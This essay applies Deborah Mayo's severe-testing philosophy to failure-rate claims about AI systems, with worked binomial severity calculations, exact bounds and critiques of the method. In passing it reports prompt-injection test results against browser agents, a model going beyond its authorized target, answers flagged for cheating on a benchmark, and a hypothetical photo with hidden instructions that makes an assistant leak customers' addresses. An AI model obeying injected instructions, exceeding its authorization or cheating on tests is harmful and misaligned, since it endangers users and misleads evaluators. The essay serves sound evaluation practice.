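# Severe testing of failure-rate claims about AI systems

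## What a failure-rate claim says and how an evaluation bears on it

A failure-rate claim about an AI system is a statement about how often the system fails at some kind of work, for example that an assistant mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 requests. Developers and outside testers usually back such claims with an evaluation, in which they run the system on a sample of tasks, score each run as a success or a failure, and count the failures. Because the claim also covers tasks that nobody has run yet, inferring it from the count is a statistical problem. The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed one answer, severe testing, whose central idea is that a good result supports a claim only if the test would probably have gone worse had the claim been false.

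AI evaluators took up this problem rather late. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that evaluations are experiments, but that people who write about them have largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. Running the largest models is expensive, so evaluators often have little data. For that reason, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats evaluation as closely related to statistical inference.

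The difficulty is clearest when no failures occur in an evaluation. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in a web page, for example, to hijack an AI agent), and attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. A result of 0% is much weaker evidence of a low failure rate after 30 trials than after 30,000.

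### What the rate is a rate of

A model's error rate is undefined until someone specifies the version of the system, how it is used, the tasks and how often each occurs, and the person or program that decides whether a run has failed.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 refused harmless but sensitive requests about five times as often in claude.ai, the company's consumer app, as it did through the API, the interface for programmers. The system card for the model (the test report that accompanies a release) gives refusal rates of 0.47% in the app and 0.09% through the API with no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). The stated margins are 0.08 and 0.02 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation of the gap. The system prompt may not fully explain it either, because the app always runs the model with its "thinking" mode on, while the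 API figure pools runs with thinking on and off.

For harmful requests the order reverses. The model gave a response that facilitated the harm in 3.66% of cases through the API and 1.46% in the app. None of these four numbers can be called the error rate of Claude Opus 5, because the app fails more often than the API if failure means refusing a harmless request, but less often if it means helping with a harmful one.

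The safeguards around a model are also part of the system. When Anthropic attacked its browser extension with prompt injections, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% against the same model with improved safeguards. Each figure comes from between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are separate systems that share an underlying model, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so a failure rate for one does not necessarily apply to the other.

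The manner of use includes the harness or scaffold, the software that feeds tasks to a model and manages what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, was 62.7% with a minimal harness common to all developers and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The score reflects how few actions the model needs, so it is not one minus a failure rate, but failure rates depend on the harness in the same way. Many outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run on the minimal harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch and admitted that the outlet had printed the same comparison itself. A better harness also doesn't help every model equally. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026),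 an analysis of 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, has a separate term for how well a particular model and scaffold suit each other, since this can change a ranking even when the models' average performance does not change.

Changing a test can change the measured rate even when the system stays the same. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it has since updated the evaluations. A change in scoring can have the same effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 first gave a score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, a test of web research. An improved cheating detector then flagged nine more answers, which Anthropic marked wrong without rerunning anything, and the score fell to 74.01%.

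The failure rate, written $p$, is the probability that a stated system, used in a stated way, fails on a task drawn at random from a stated task distribution, as judged by a stated scorer. The task distribution is the whole population of tasks that the claim is about and how often each occurs.

### A fixed benchmark and the tasks beyond it

Even with careful naming, a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions, can refer to either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), formally separates them. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

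Suppose a system gets 170 of 200 questions right. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is 85%, and no inference is needed. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so a second run might get 168 or 173 right, and evaluators have to estimate even benchmark accuracy. They can make that estimate as precise as they like by rerunning the same 200 questions. Estimating generalized accuracy always requires statistical inference from a sample to a population, because rerunning the same questions doesn't show how the system does on others.

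*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark of 37 questions, reports both sources of uncertainty. A model's average score varied from run to run with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 0.08. The uncertainty from having only 37 questions was 0.15. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so the total for a single run is 0.17. Averaging over many runs would shrink the 0.08 toward zero but leave the 0.15 unchanged.

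This is why the intervals around generalized accuracy are wider. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark while the same data show no significant difference over the wider population. Both findings are correct because they concern different quantities.

A claim meant to guide the use of a system is nearly always about the wider population. If each run either passes or fails, $p$ is one minus generalized accuracy. The word "similar" is the weak point. Miller supposes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This makes the mathematics work, but for most benchmarks somebody wrote the questions rather than drawing them at random. An evaluator who samples at random from a log of real requests is in a better position, because that population exists and the evaluator can say what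 is in it.

### The binomial model

Call one run of the system on one task a trial. Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ trials, each trial has the same probability $p$ of failure, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the probabilities for the others. Then the probability of exactly $x$ failures is

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x}\, p^x (1-p)^{n-x}.$$

The factor $p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$ is the probability of one particular pattern of $x$ failures and $n-x$ successes. The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{x}$ is the number of such patterns. A clean result has only one pattern, so the formula reduces to $(1-p)^n$.

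If a system fails 1 time in 10, the probability of no failures in 30 tasks is $0.9^{30} \approx 0.042$. The probability of exactly one failure is about 0.141, and of exactly two about 0.228.

Trials can all have the same failure probability $p$ even if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose one system always fails on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, while another fails a tenth of the time on every task. If the evaluator draws each task at random and runs it once, the number of failures follows the same binomial distribution for both systems, because before the draw each trial has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in failure.

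They come apart on a rerun. The first system will fail on the same tasks again, while the second will fail on a fresh selection. Real models show both patterns. NIST found that a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables the models were more consistent from run to run on any one question, and differed more from question to question. So thirty tasks with ten runs each do not amount to 300 independent trials, and Miller warns against pooling the answers as if they did. (Trials can depend on each other in other ways as well.)

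### Hypotheses, errors and likelihoods

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the hypothesis under test, and an *alternative*, the possibility that the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose the claim in the small case above is that $p$ is below 0.1. The null hypothesis is then that the claim is false, so $p$ is 0.1 or more, and the alternative is that the claim is true. The evaluator runs 30 tasks and accepts the claim only if there are no failures.

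A *type I error* is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Here that means accepting the claim when the system fails at least 1 time in 10. If $p$ is exactly 0.1, the probability of this error is 0.042. A clean result is less likely for any higher $p$, so 0.042 is the highest this probability can be.

The opposite mistake, a *type II error*, is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. Suppose the system fails only 1 time in 50, so the claim is true. The evaluator will still withhold the claim if the system fails even once in 30 tasks, which has probability $1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$. *Power* is the probability of avoiding this error, here about 0.55. It depends on the true failure rate, and for a system that fails 1 time in 20 it is only about 0.21.

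The choice of null hypothesis matters. If an evaluator assumes the system is fine until failures pile up, a tiny test favours the developer, since a system that fails 1 time in 10 has a 35% chance of completing ten tasks without a failure. In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, Mayo and Cox (2006) recall that Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of this theory of testing, called it "dangerous" to treat a null hypothesis as confirmed merely because a test had not rejected it, if the test had little chance of detecting an important departure from it.

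A *confidence level* belongs to a method for computing intervals. A method with a 95% confidence level yields intervals that contain the true value in 95% of samples, or close to it if the method is approximate. Miller's version takes the observed share $\bar{s}$ of correct answers and computes a standard error, the typical distance between such a share and the true value:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}.$$

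A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score. In Miller's invented example, a model gets 65.5% of 5,000 questions right, so the interval runs from about 64.2% to 66.8%. The 95% is the approximate share of intervals that would contain the true score if the method were repeated over many samples, not the probability that the true score lies in this particular interval.

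This formula doesn't work when there are no failures. In that case $\bar{s}$ is 1, the standard error is 0, and the interval has zero width, which would mean that thirty successes had proved that the system never fails. The same problem can arise in system cards. In Anthropic's results on child safety, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of harmless responses through the API is 99.95% with a margin of 0.05 points, and Claude Opus 5's is 100.00% with no margin, although the second rate is uncertain too. The binomial formula still works when there are no failures, since $(1-p)^n$ is a valid probability for every $p$.

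The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. After 30 trials without a failure, the likelihood of $p = 0.1$ is 0.042 and the likelihood of $p = 0.02$ is 0.545. The ratio of the two, called the *likelihood ratio*, is about 13, so this result was about 13 times as probable under the lower failure rate as under the higher one. The lower rate is not necessarily 13 times as probable as the higher one, because their relative probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the trials.

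The likelihood of $p = 0.1$ and the probability of a type I error are both 0.042 here because only one result, zero failures, leads to acceptance. If the evaluator also accepted the claim after a single failure, the type I error probability at $p = 0.1$ would be the sum for both results, about 0.18, whereas the likelihood of $p = 0.1$ after one observed failure would be 0.141. An error probability includes results that the evaluator could have observed but did not. Schools of statistics have long disagreed about whether such results should count in assessing evidence.

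### Three hundred tasks

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders, and the claim is that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. An evaluator fixes the version and settings, draws 300 tasks at random from customers' requests, and runs each once. Trained reviewers mark an answer as a failure if it would mislead the customer. Assume for now that the trials are independent and the reviewers are always right. The evaluator finds 0, 1 or 2 failures.

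In each of these cases the observed share of failures is below 1 in 100, so the raw percentage agrees with the claim every time. But a system for which the claim is false could also have produced such a result. The closest case is a system that fails exactly 1 time in 100. Its probability of a clean result is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} = 0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If $p$ is 0.01, about one in twenty evaluations of 300 answers would have no failures. The 0.049 is the probability of that result under this assumption, not the probability that the claim is false. What justifies drawing a conclusion about the assistant from this number, and does any of that justification remain if one or two of the 300 answers were failures?

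## The severity requirement

The figure of 0.049 for the 300 tasks helps justify a conclusion about the assistant because it shows that at least one failure was very probable if the claim was false. Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos made this reasoning into a general requirement. As Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, define it, a claim passes a severe test if

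1. the data agree with the claim, and
2. the test would very probably have given a result that agrees less well with the claim, had the claim been false.

A result with no failures on 300 tasks agrees with the claim that $p$ is below 0.01. Any result with at least one failure would agree less well, and the probability of such a result is 0.951 if $p$ is exactly 0.01 and higher if $p$ is higher. If the evaluator had seen one failure, only results with two or more would have agreed less well. Those are less probable, so the claim would have passed with lower severity.

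The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's 1996 book, condenses the second condition into a single probability. With the symbols slightly changed, it is

$$\text{SEV} = P\big(d(X, C) > d(x, C)\big), \quad \text{calculated as if } C \text{ were false.}$$

Here $C$ is the claim, $x$ is the actual result, $X$ is the result of a hypothetical run of the same test, and $d$ measures how much a result disagrees with the claim.

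### Weak and strong severity

The requirement has a weak form that few people would dispute. If a method was practically guaranteed to agree with a claim whether or not the claim was true, the agreement is no evidence for the claim. Mayo's *How My Book Begins* (2019) calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". A slim chance that the method would have disagreed isn't enough to make its agreement count as evidence.

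The strong form adds that a claim gains support when it passes a test that would very likely have shown the claim to be false if it were. This doesn't follow from the weak form, since someone could agree that we learn nothing from a poor test and still deny that passing a good one is a reason to rely on the claim. An evaluator needs the strong form to say anything positive about an assistant.

The severity requirement also guides test design. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a procedure for trying to refute the claim that an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict and not something else. The procedure is meant to detect, with high probability, any algorithm for which that claim is false.

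### One result, several claims

Severity depends on the test, the result and the claim together, and Mayo and Spanos write it as SEV(test, result, claim). Calling a 300-task evaluation severe makes little sense without saying which claim it severely tested.

The same clean result is a much less severe test of the claim that the assistant fails less than 1 time in 1,000. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure ($0.999^{300} \approx 0.741$), so the severity for this claim is only about 0.26, compared with 0.95 for the claim of 1 in 100. With 30 clean trials instead of 300, the severity for the claim of 1 in 100 also falls to about 0.26.

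The 0.26 is not the probability that the claim is true, because a test can probe both a claim and its denial badly. If 0.26 were that probability, the opposite claim, that $p$ is at least 0.001, would have probability 0.74. But a clean result is no evidence for that claim either, since zero failures is the result that agrees with it least.

### Performance, belief and probing

Mayo and Spanos illustrate their reasoning with a student who earns a very high score on a challenging exam. The score agrees with the claim that she has mastered most of the material. A student who hadn't mastered most of it would almost never score so high, so the second condition holds too. (The claim is only about *most* of the material. A student with one gap could easily have got the same score, so the exam is a much weaker test of the claim that she has mastered everything. And if she had seen the questions beforehand,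 the same score would test neither claim.)

Mayo and Spanos justify the inference about her on the grounds that she would probably have scored lower if she hadn't learned the material, so the score is evidence about this student in particular. Another justification appeals to the long-run *performance* of the method, since a teacher who infers mastery from every score this high will rarely be wrong.

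The answers differ when a method has a low error rate overall but provides no evidence for a particular claim. Imagine a laboratory that picks 96 of every 100 systems at random and examines them so thoroughly that it never approves a false claim about them. It approves the other four without looking. A false claim then has only a 4% chance of approval, but the laboratory has no evidence about any system it didn't examine. Mayo still thinks performance is the right goal for some jobs, such as deciding which of tens of millions of particle collisions to record (*Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd Stop)*, 2025, reposted from her 2018 book).

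Probability can also express a degree of *belief* in a claim, or of support for it. Many Bayesians hold that this is its main role in inference, a view Mayo calls probabilism. But Mayo (2018) points out in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* that a claim can be probable and still badly tested by the data at hand. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable, if not necessary, before they came to regard its existence as well tested around 2012. Similarly, before anyone has run a new version of an assistant, its developer may have good reasons to expect it to fail rarely.

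Severity concerns what Mayo calls *probativeness*, which is how thoroughly a test has probed for ways the claim could be false. She doesn't object to people also asking how probable a claim is, but she thinks that is a different question.

### Popper, Neyman and Pearson

The term "severity" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories. Popper accepted observations as support for a theory only if they were severe tests of it. Mayo keeps this requirement but objects that he never adequately defined severity. In *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, Mayo (2024) attributes this failure to his hostility to induction and his unfamiliarity with statistical methods.

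Popper and Mayo also disagree about what a theory gains by surviving its tests. For Popper, saying that a theory has survived at most describes its past performance, and doesn't entitle anyone to rely on it. A company about to let its assistant answer the next customer needs grounds for relying on that answer. Mayo accepts the inductive step that Popper refused, and infers that a flaw is absent if a test had a high probability of revealing it and didn't.

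The statistics come from Neyman and his collaborator Egon Pearson, who attached probabilities to methods instead of hypotheses. Mayo does the same, but she rejects Neyman's view that a test is basically a rule for "inductive behaviour" and finds a bare verdict of accept or reject too coarse.

An example from Mayo and Spanos shows how coarse a measure power can be. Suppose someone takes 100 measurements to check whether the average lead concentration in blood is above 12. The sample average has a standard error of 0.2, and the test signals an excess if it is above 12.4. If the true average is 12.2, the test has only a 17% chance of signalling an excess. Going by power alone, the absence of a signal is poor evidence that the true average is no higher than 12.2.

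But power is the same whether the measured average is 12.39, just short of a signal, or 11.8. Severity replaces the fixed cutoff of 12.4 with the measured average. If the true average were 12.2, the probability of measuring more than 11.8 would be 0.977, and more than 12.39 would be 0.171. So 11.8 is strong evidence that the true average is at most 12.2, and 12.39 is weak evidence of it.

Power and severity are easy to confuse, and the Bactra reviewer admits he confused them until Mayo corrected him. A loose definition can also hide the difference. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) states the second condition as a high probability that the claim "would not have passed the test if it were false". If passing means clearing a fixed cutoff, this condition ignores how well the actual result agreed with the claim. The 2006 definition accounts for this with the phrase "agrees less well".

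### Clean results that teach little

The simplest way to get a clean result is to use easy tasks. Suppose the assistant makes mistakes only when a customer asks about two orders at once. These requests are a tenth of the total, and the assistant gets a tenth of them wrong, so its failure rate is 1 in 100. If the evaluator's suite happens to contain only single-order requests, the assistant will pass every time. The calculation that gave 0.951 doesn't apply to this suite, because it assumed a random draw from customers' requests. The result may still be good evidence for a narrower claim about single-order requests.

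A test suite can also become easy as systems improve. TIME reports that one language benchmark was considered solved a year after its release, and that AI systems matched human performance on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, within two years.

One way to check whether a test could have detected an effect is to show that it detects a comparable one. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), which cites Mayo and Spanos, does this in a study of whether Popper-inspired instructions help a model write correct code. A strong model might score near the maximum without help, which would hide any benefit, so the study included a very small model with plenty of room to improve. Other changes to the prompt, such as adding structure or only labels, raised that model's best-of-eight performance by roughly 20 to 22 points, which shows that the setup could register an improvement. This is a good check, though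 a very small model might also be too weak to use instructions that would help a larger one.

Now suppose the tasks are well chosen but the scorer marks every answer as correct, perhaps because of a programming error. The evaluation will produce a clean result whether the assistant fails 1 time in 1,000 or every time. The probability of a worse result is zero whether the evaluation has 300 tasks or 30,000, so the severity is zero for every claim about $p$ that a clean result could seem to support.

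The hardest case is a tester who works hard and honestly but uses methods that can't find the fault. For example, a team might spend six months typing requests designed to make an assistant reveal other customers' addresses, and never succeed. The assistant does reveal addresses if a customer uploads a photograph containing hidden instructions, but the team never uploaded one. The team may have severely tested the claim that typed requests can't extract an address, but it hasn't tested the claim that customers' addresses are safe.

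This problem is probably common. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% cover only risks their designers defined in advance, for example by trying a fixed set of prompts to get around a model's safeguards. A good result on such a benchmark can be evidence about those risks, but it isn't evidence that there are no others. An evaluator also can't calculate the probability of finding a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. The best response is usually to narrow the claim to the faults the methods could have found.

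### The fallacies of acceptance and rejection

Treating a null hypothesis as confirmed because a weak test hasn't rejected it is a *fallacy of acceptance*, a mistake Neyman called "dangerous". Mayo and Spanos give the example of "Ms Rosy", who uses the lead test above. The measured average is 12.3, below the cutoff of 12.4, so the test signals no excess. She concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But if the true average were 12.1, there would be an 84% chance of measuring 12.3 or less, so her conclusion passes with a severity of only 0.16. The same result is excellent evidence for the weaker claim that the true average is at most 13, which passes with a severity of 0.9997.

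AI developers can make this mistake when a small test of an updated system finds no statistically significant rise in failures and they report that the update made nothing worse. They should instead report how large a rise the test would probably have detected.

A *fallacy of rejection* is the opposite mistake of inferring too much from the rejection of a null hypothesis. One version is to exaggerate the size of an effect. In an example from Mayo and Spanos's *The Error-Statistical Philosophy*, the null hypothesis is that an average is zero, individual observations have a standard deviation of 1, and the measured average is three standard errors above zero. With 25 observations, the measured average is 0.6, and the claim that the true average is above 0.2 passes with severity 0.97. With 400 observations, the measured average is only 0.15, and the severity for the same claim is 0.16. The two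 results are equally significant, but the one from the larger sample indicates a smaller effect.

Someone could make the same error with the assistant's result of no failures in 300 tasks. This result is a reason to reject the hypothesis that the assistant fails at least 1 time in 100, but it is far too weak to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Another version of the fallacy is to infer an explanation from a statistical claim. Even if the assistant's failure rate is certainly below 1 in 100, the rate may be low because the assistant understands the company's refund policy or because hardly any customers ask about refunds. Testing an explanation severely requires an experiment that would probably have come out differently if the explanation were wrong.

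### Severity without numbers

Many claims about AI systems don't come with a probability model, but evaluators can still judge how severely they have tested such claims. In Mayo's main example, from *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd Stop)*, she weighs herself on three well-calibrated scales before a trip to Britain. All three show the extra 3 pounds when she holds three copies of her one-pound book. When she comes home, every scale shows a gain of 4 to 5 pounds and still weighs the books correctly. She concludes that she has gained about 4 pounds.

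She needs no calculation to reach this conclusion, because it would be a preposterous coincidence if all three scales weighed the books correctly and went wrong only for her. She also uses the example to defend the strong principle, since the procedure teaches her something about her weight today as well as being rarely wrong in the long run.

In informal cases, Mayo and Spanos use rough grades, such as "highly", "reasonably well" or "poorly" probed. An evaluator could test the reviewers by including some answers with known errors among those they mark. If the reviewers catch nearly all of these errors, finding none in another answer is stronger evidence that it is correct.

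Mayo also uses the scales to argue that a conclusion can be more reliable than any single premise behind it, which she calls "lift-off". A favorable review of her 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that she doesn't specify when this happens and when the uncertainties in the premises accumulate instead. The objection is fair, though the example suggests that the instruments must at least be able to expose each other's errors. Three automated scorers built on the same language model may miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of three unrelated scales.

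### Mayo-Wilson's objection

The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson thinks Mayo's two conditions are less precise than they look. He focuses on data-dredging, or searching through data for an impressive result. In one of Mayo's examples, a drug company hires scientists to show that its drug is beneficial. They find none of the benefits the company hoped for, so they keep searching until they find an improvement on some other measure, B. Mayo concludes that they haven't tested their claim severely, because they would have found some improvement whatever the drug did.

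Mayo-Wilson replies that if the scientists were bound to find some benefit, they haven't tested the claim that the drug has *some* benefit, but they may still have evidence for the specific claim that it improves B. When he marks logic exams, he is certain to find that some student scored highest, yet adding up the marks still gives him evidence that it was Roshan. Similarly, a cigarette company couldn't dismiss the link with lung cancer by saying that it had looked at hundreds of diseases and was bound to find something. He thinks Mayo confuses the reliability of a procedure before the data come in with the evidence the data provide.

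In her 2024 lecture, Mayo says that dredging is a fault only when it reduces severity, and that it can even increase severity. So she could reply by applying the second condition to each specific claim. If Roshan hadn't scored highest, adding up the marks would almost certainly have put another student on top, so the claim about Roshan passes severely. The link between smoking and lung cancer is far too strong for a search through a few hundred diseases to produce by chance.

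The drug case is harder. Suppose the scientists examined 20 independent measures, and a useless drug had a 5% chance of looking good on each. If the test is the analysis of B alone, the chance of a misleading result is 5%, and the claim about B seems well tested. If the test is the whole search, the chance that a useless drug looks good on at least one measure is about 64%. Mayo and Spanos say that error probabilities need adjusting when a procedure changes how well the error of interest is probed. That favours the 64% figure, since the scientists would have reported whichever benefit turned up. But the two conditions don't settle what counts as "the test", and to that extent Mayo-Wilson is right. An evaluator who tries 20 kinds of task and reports only the one without failures also has to decide what counts as the test before calculating severity.

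## Calculating severity from a count of failures

Suppose the evaluator of the assistant that answers questions about orders planned a single evaluation of 300 randomly drawn tasks and will report it whatever the result, so it is clear what counts as the test. The binomial model then gives the severity of any claim that the failure rate $p$ is below a value $p_1$.

Say the evaluator sees $x$ failures in $n$ trials. A result with more failures would agree less well with the claim, so the severity is the probability of more than $x$ failures, calculated as if $p$ were $p_1$:

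$$\text{SEV}(p < p_1) = P(X > x;\ p = p_1) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p_1^k (1-p_1)^{n-k}.$$

A clean result leaves only one term to subtract, which is how the claim of 1 in 100 got its 0.951. If there is one failure, the evaluator also subtracts the probability of exactly one failure at $p = 0.01$, which is 0.149, and the severity falls to 0.802. A second failure takes away another 0.224 and leaves 0.578. The same calculation for other claims gives:

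| Claim | 0 failures in 300 | 1 failure | 2 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ is below 2% | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.940 |
| $p$ is below 1% | 0.951 | 0.802 | 0.578 |
| $p$ is below 0.5% | 0.778 | 0.443 | 0.191 |
| $p$ is below 0.1% | 0.259 | 0.037 | 0.004 |

Two failures in 300 trials are weak evidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%. The observed rate is 0.67%, but a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would have two or fewer failures in 42% of such evaluations. The result is good evidence that the rate is below 2%, so an evaluation with a failure or two can still support a weaker claim.

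### Why one failure rate can stand for all the others

The formula assumes that $p$ is exactly $p_1$, although the claim is also false if $p$ is higher. Using $p_1$ is enough because raising $p$ can only increase the probability of seeing more than $x$ failures. Suppose a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each task, and the task fails if its number is below $p$. With the same numbers, raising $p$ can turn successes into failures but never the reverse, so the number of failures cannot go down.

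If the assistant fails 2 times in 100, for example, the probability of at least one failure in 300 tasks is 0.998, compared with 0.951 at the boundary value of 1 in 100. The boundary value therefore gives the lowest probability of at least one failure if the claim is false. Mayo and Spanos use the same argument for averages.

The argument depends on a model in which each way the claim could be false corresponds to a single failure rate. Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, objects that Mayo gives no general method for calculating a probability "if the claim were false". For example, the hypothesis that a coin's long-run share of heads is $r$ would be false if the share were any other number, but also if the share never settled down in an endless sequence of tosses. Dale sees no clear way to combine these possibilities into one probability distribution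 without something like a Bayesian prior to weight them.

The binomial model avoids this difficulty only by excluding most of the possibilities. It assumes a single fixed failure rate between 0 and 1, so it can't represent an assistant whose rate drifts from week to week.

Dale also describes a problem within the model. A single tail is enough to refute the hypothesis that all flips of a coin land heads. Yet for any planned number of flips, a coin could be so biased towards heads that it would probably show no tails. On a strict reading of Mayo's definition, then, nobody can severely test the hypothesis.

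The equivalent claim about the assistant is that it never fails. This claim is false even if the assistant fails 1 task in a million, but an assistant with that failure rate has only a 0.03% chance of failing even once in 300 tasks. The chance of seeing a failure approaches zero as the failure rate does, so the severity of "never fails" is zero after any number of trials without a failure.

This seems to be the right answer, because 300 clean answers are no evidence against a failure rate of 1 in a million, but Dale thinks it is a defect in the definition. His alternative does worse here. It replaces probability with "surprise", the share of possible patterns of results that a hypothesis excludes. Ten tasks have 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure, and "never fails" excludes all but one. Ten clean tasks would therefore give that hypothesis a surprise of 0.999, even though a system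 that fails 1 time in 100 would also complete all ten 90% of the time.

His more general complaint is harder to answer. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, asks for a test that would probably have found the hypothesis "false (or specifically flawed)" if it was. Under the wording in brackets, an evaluator can name a flaw, such as a failure rate of at least 1 in 100, and calculate the chance of detecting it, but has then tested only for that flaw. A claim like "the assistant is safe" comes with no list of flaws and no statistical model, so the evaluator can't apply the formula to it.

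### Claims that the rate is high

A customer who suspects the assistant is worse than advertised will want to test the reverse claim, that $p$ exceeds $p_1$. Now a result agrees less well with the claim if it has *fewer* failures:

$$\text{SEV}(p > p_1) = P(X < x;\ p = p_1).$$

After two failures in 300, the claim that $p$ exceeds 0.1% passes with severity 0.963, because a system that fails 1 time in 1,000 would almost always have at most one failure in 300. The severity is only 0.557 for the claim that $p$ exceeds 0.5%, and 0.191 for the claim that $p$ is below 0.5%, so the evaluation is poor evidence for either claim. These two severities add up to 0.748 because neither includes the probability of exactly two failures when $p$ is 0.5%, which is 0.252.

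Mayo and Spanos define the severity of such claims slightly differently, by including results equal to the observed one. In their examples, the two severities always add up to 1. Including equal results makes no difference for a continuous measurement, like the average concentration of lead in blood, because the probability of getting exactly the same average twice is zero. But counts are often equal, and replacing "fewer than two failures" with "no more than two" raises the severity of the claim that $p$ exceeds 0.5% from 0.557 to 0.809.

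An evaluation with no failures shows why the severity formula should count only results with fewer failures than observed, and exclude ties. No result can have fewer than zero failures, so the claim that $p$ exceeds 1 in 10,000 gets a severity of zero, as it should. If the formula included ties, the severity after 300 trials would be $0.9999^{300} \approx 0.97$, and an evaluation with no failures would be strong evidence for that claim.

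### The rule of three and exact bounds

Instead of choosing a claim and calculating its severity, an evaluator can choose a severity and look for the strongest claim that reaches it. For a clean result and a severity of 0.95, this means solving

$$(1-p_1)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ln(1-p_1) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00.$$

When $p_1$ is small, $\ln(1-p_1)$ is very close to $-p_1$, so

$$p_1 \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

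Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives 1% after 300 clean trials (the exact solution is 0.994%), 10% after 30 (the exact solution is 9.5%), and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, it gives about 2.3%, provided the scenarios behave like independent random draws from the attacks the claim is about.

If there were failures, the evaluator solves the same equation with more terms to find the rate $p_U$ at which the probability of $x$ or fewer failures is 0.05. There is no simple formula for $p_U$, but any statistics package can compute it. For 300 trials, $p_U$ is 1.57% after one failure and 2.08% after two.

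These are one-sided versions of the *Clopper–Pearson* bounds, often called "exact" because they are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. The usual two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. Its lower limit is the rate $p_L$ for which the claim that $p$ exceeds $p_L$ has severity 0.975, calculated with the "fewer" formula.

An upper bound found this way is too low in at most 5% of evaluations, whatever the true rate is. The bound falls below the true rate only when the count of failures is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is under 5%. This holds for the largest such count, so the probability of getting any of these counts is also under 5%.

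The bound is often more reliable than its stated confidence level, because the number of failures must be a whole number. With 300 trials, the bound can never be lower than 0.994%, so it is always correct for a system with a failure rate below that. If the true rate is 1.5%, the bound is wrong only when no failures occur, which happens about 1% of the time.

Each point on the curve of severity against $p_1$ is an upper bound on the failure rate at some confidence level. With no failures in 300 tasks, severity reaches 0.5 at a failure rate of 0.23%, 0.95 at 0.99% and 0.99 at 1.52%. In *Severity Testing*, Perezgonzalez therefore proposes reading severity from confidence intervals as a shortcut.

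Mayo and Spanos object that a single confidence interval treats all the values inside it alike. After 300 clean tasks, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.994%, and a reader could take this as support for the claim that $p$ is below 0.1%, even though that claim has a severity of only 0.26. This is a good reason to report several points on the severity curve, but a weak argument against confidence intervals, since intervals at several confidence levels give the same numbers.

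### How severity differs from a p-value and from power

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from what the null hypothesis predicts as the actual result, if the null hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis is that the assistant fails at least 1 time in 100, the p-value after one failure is the probability of at most one failure at $p = 0.01$, which is 0.198. The severity of the claim that $p$ is below 1% is one minus the p-value, or 0.802.

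In this case, severity contains no information that a p-value lacks, but evaluators use that information differently. An evaluator who calculates one p-value, sees that 0.198 is above the customary 0.05 and reports "not significant" misses that the same data are strong evidence for a rate below 2%.

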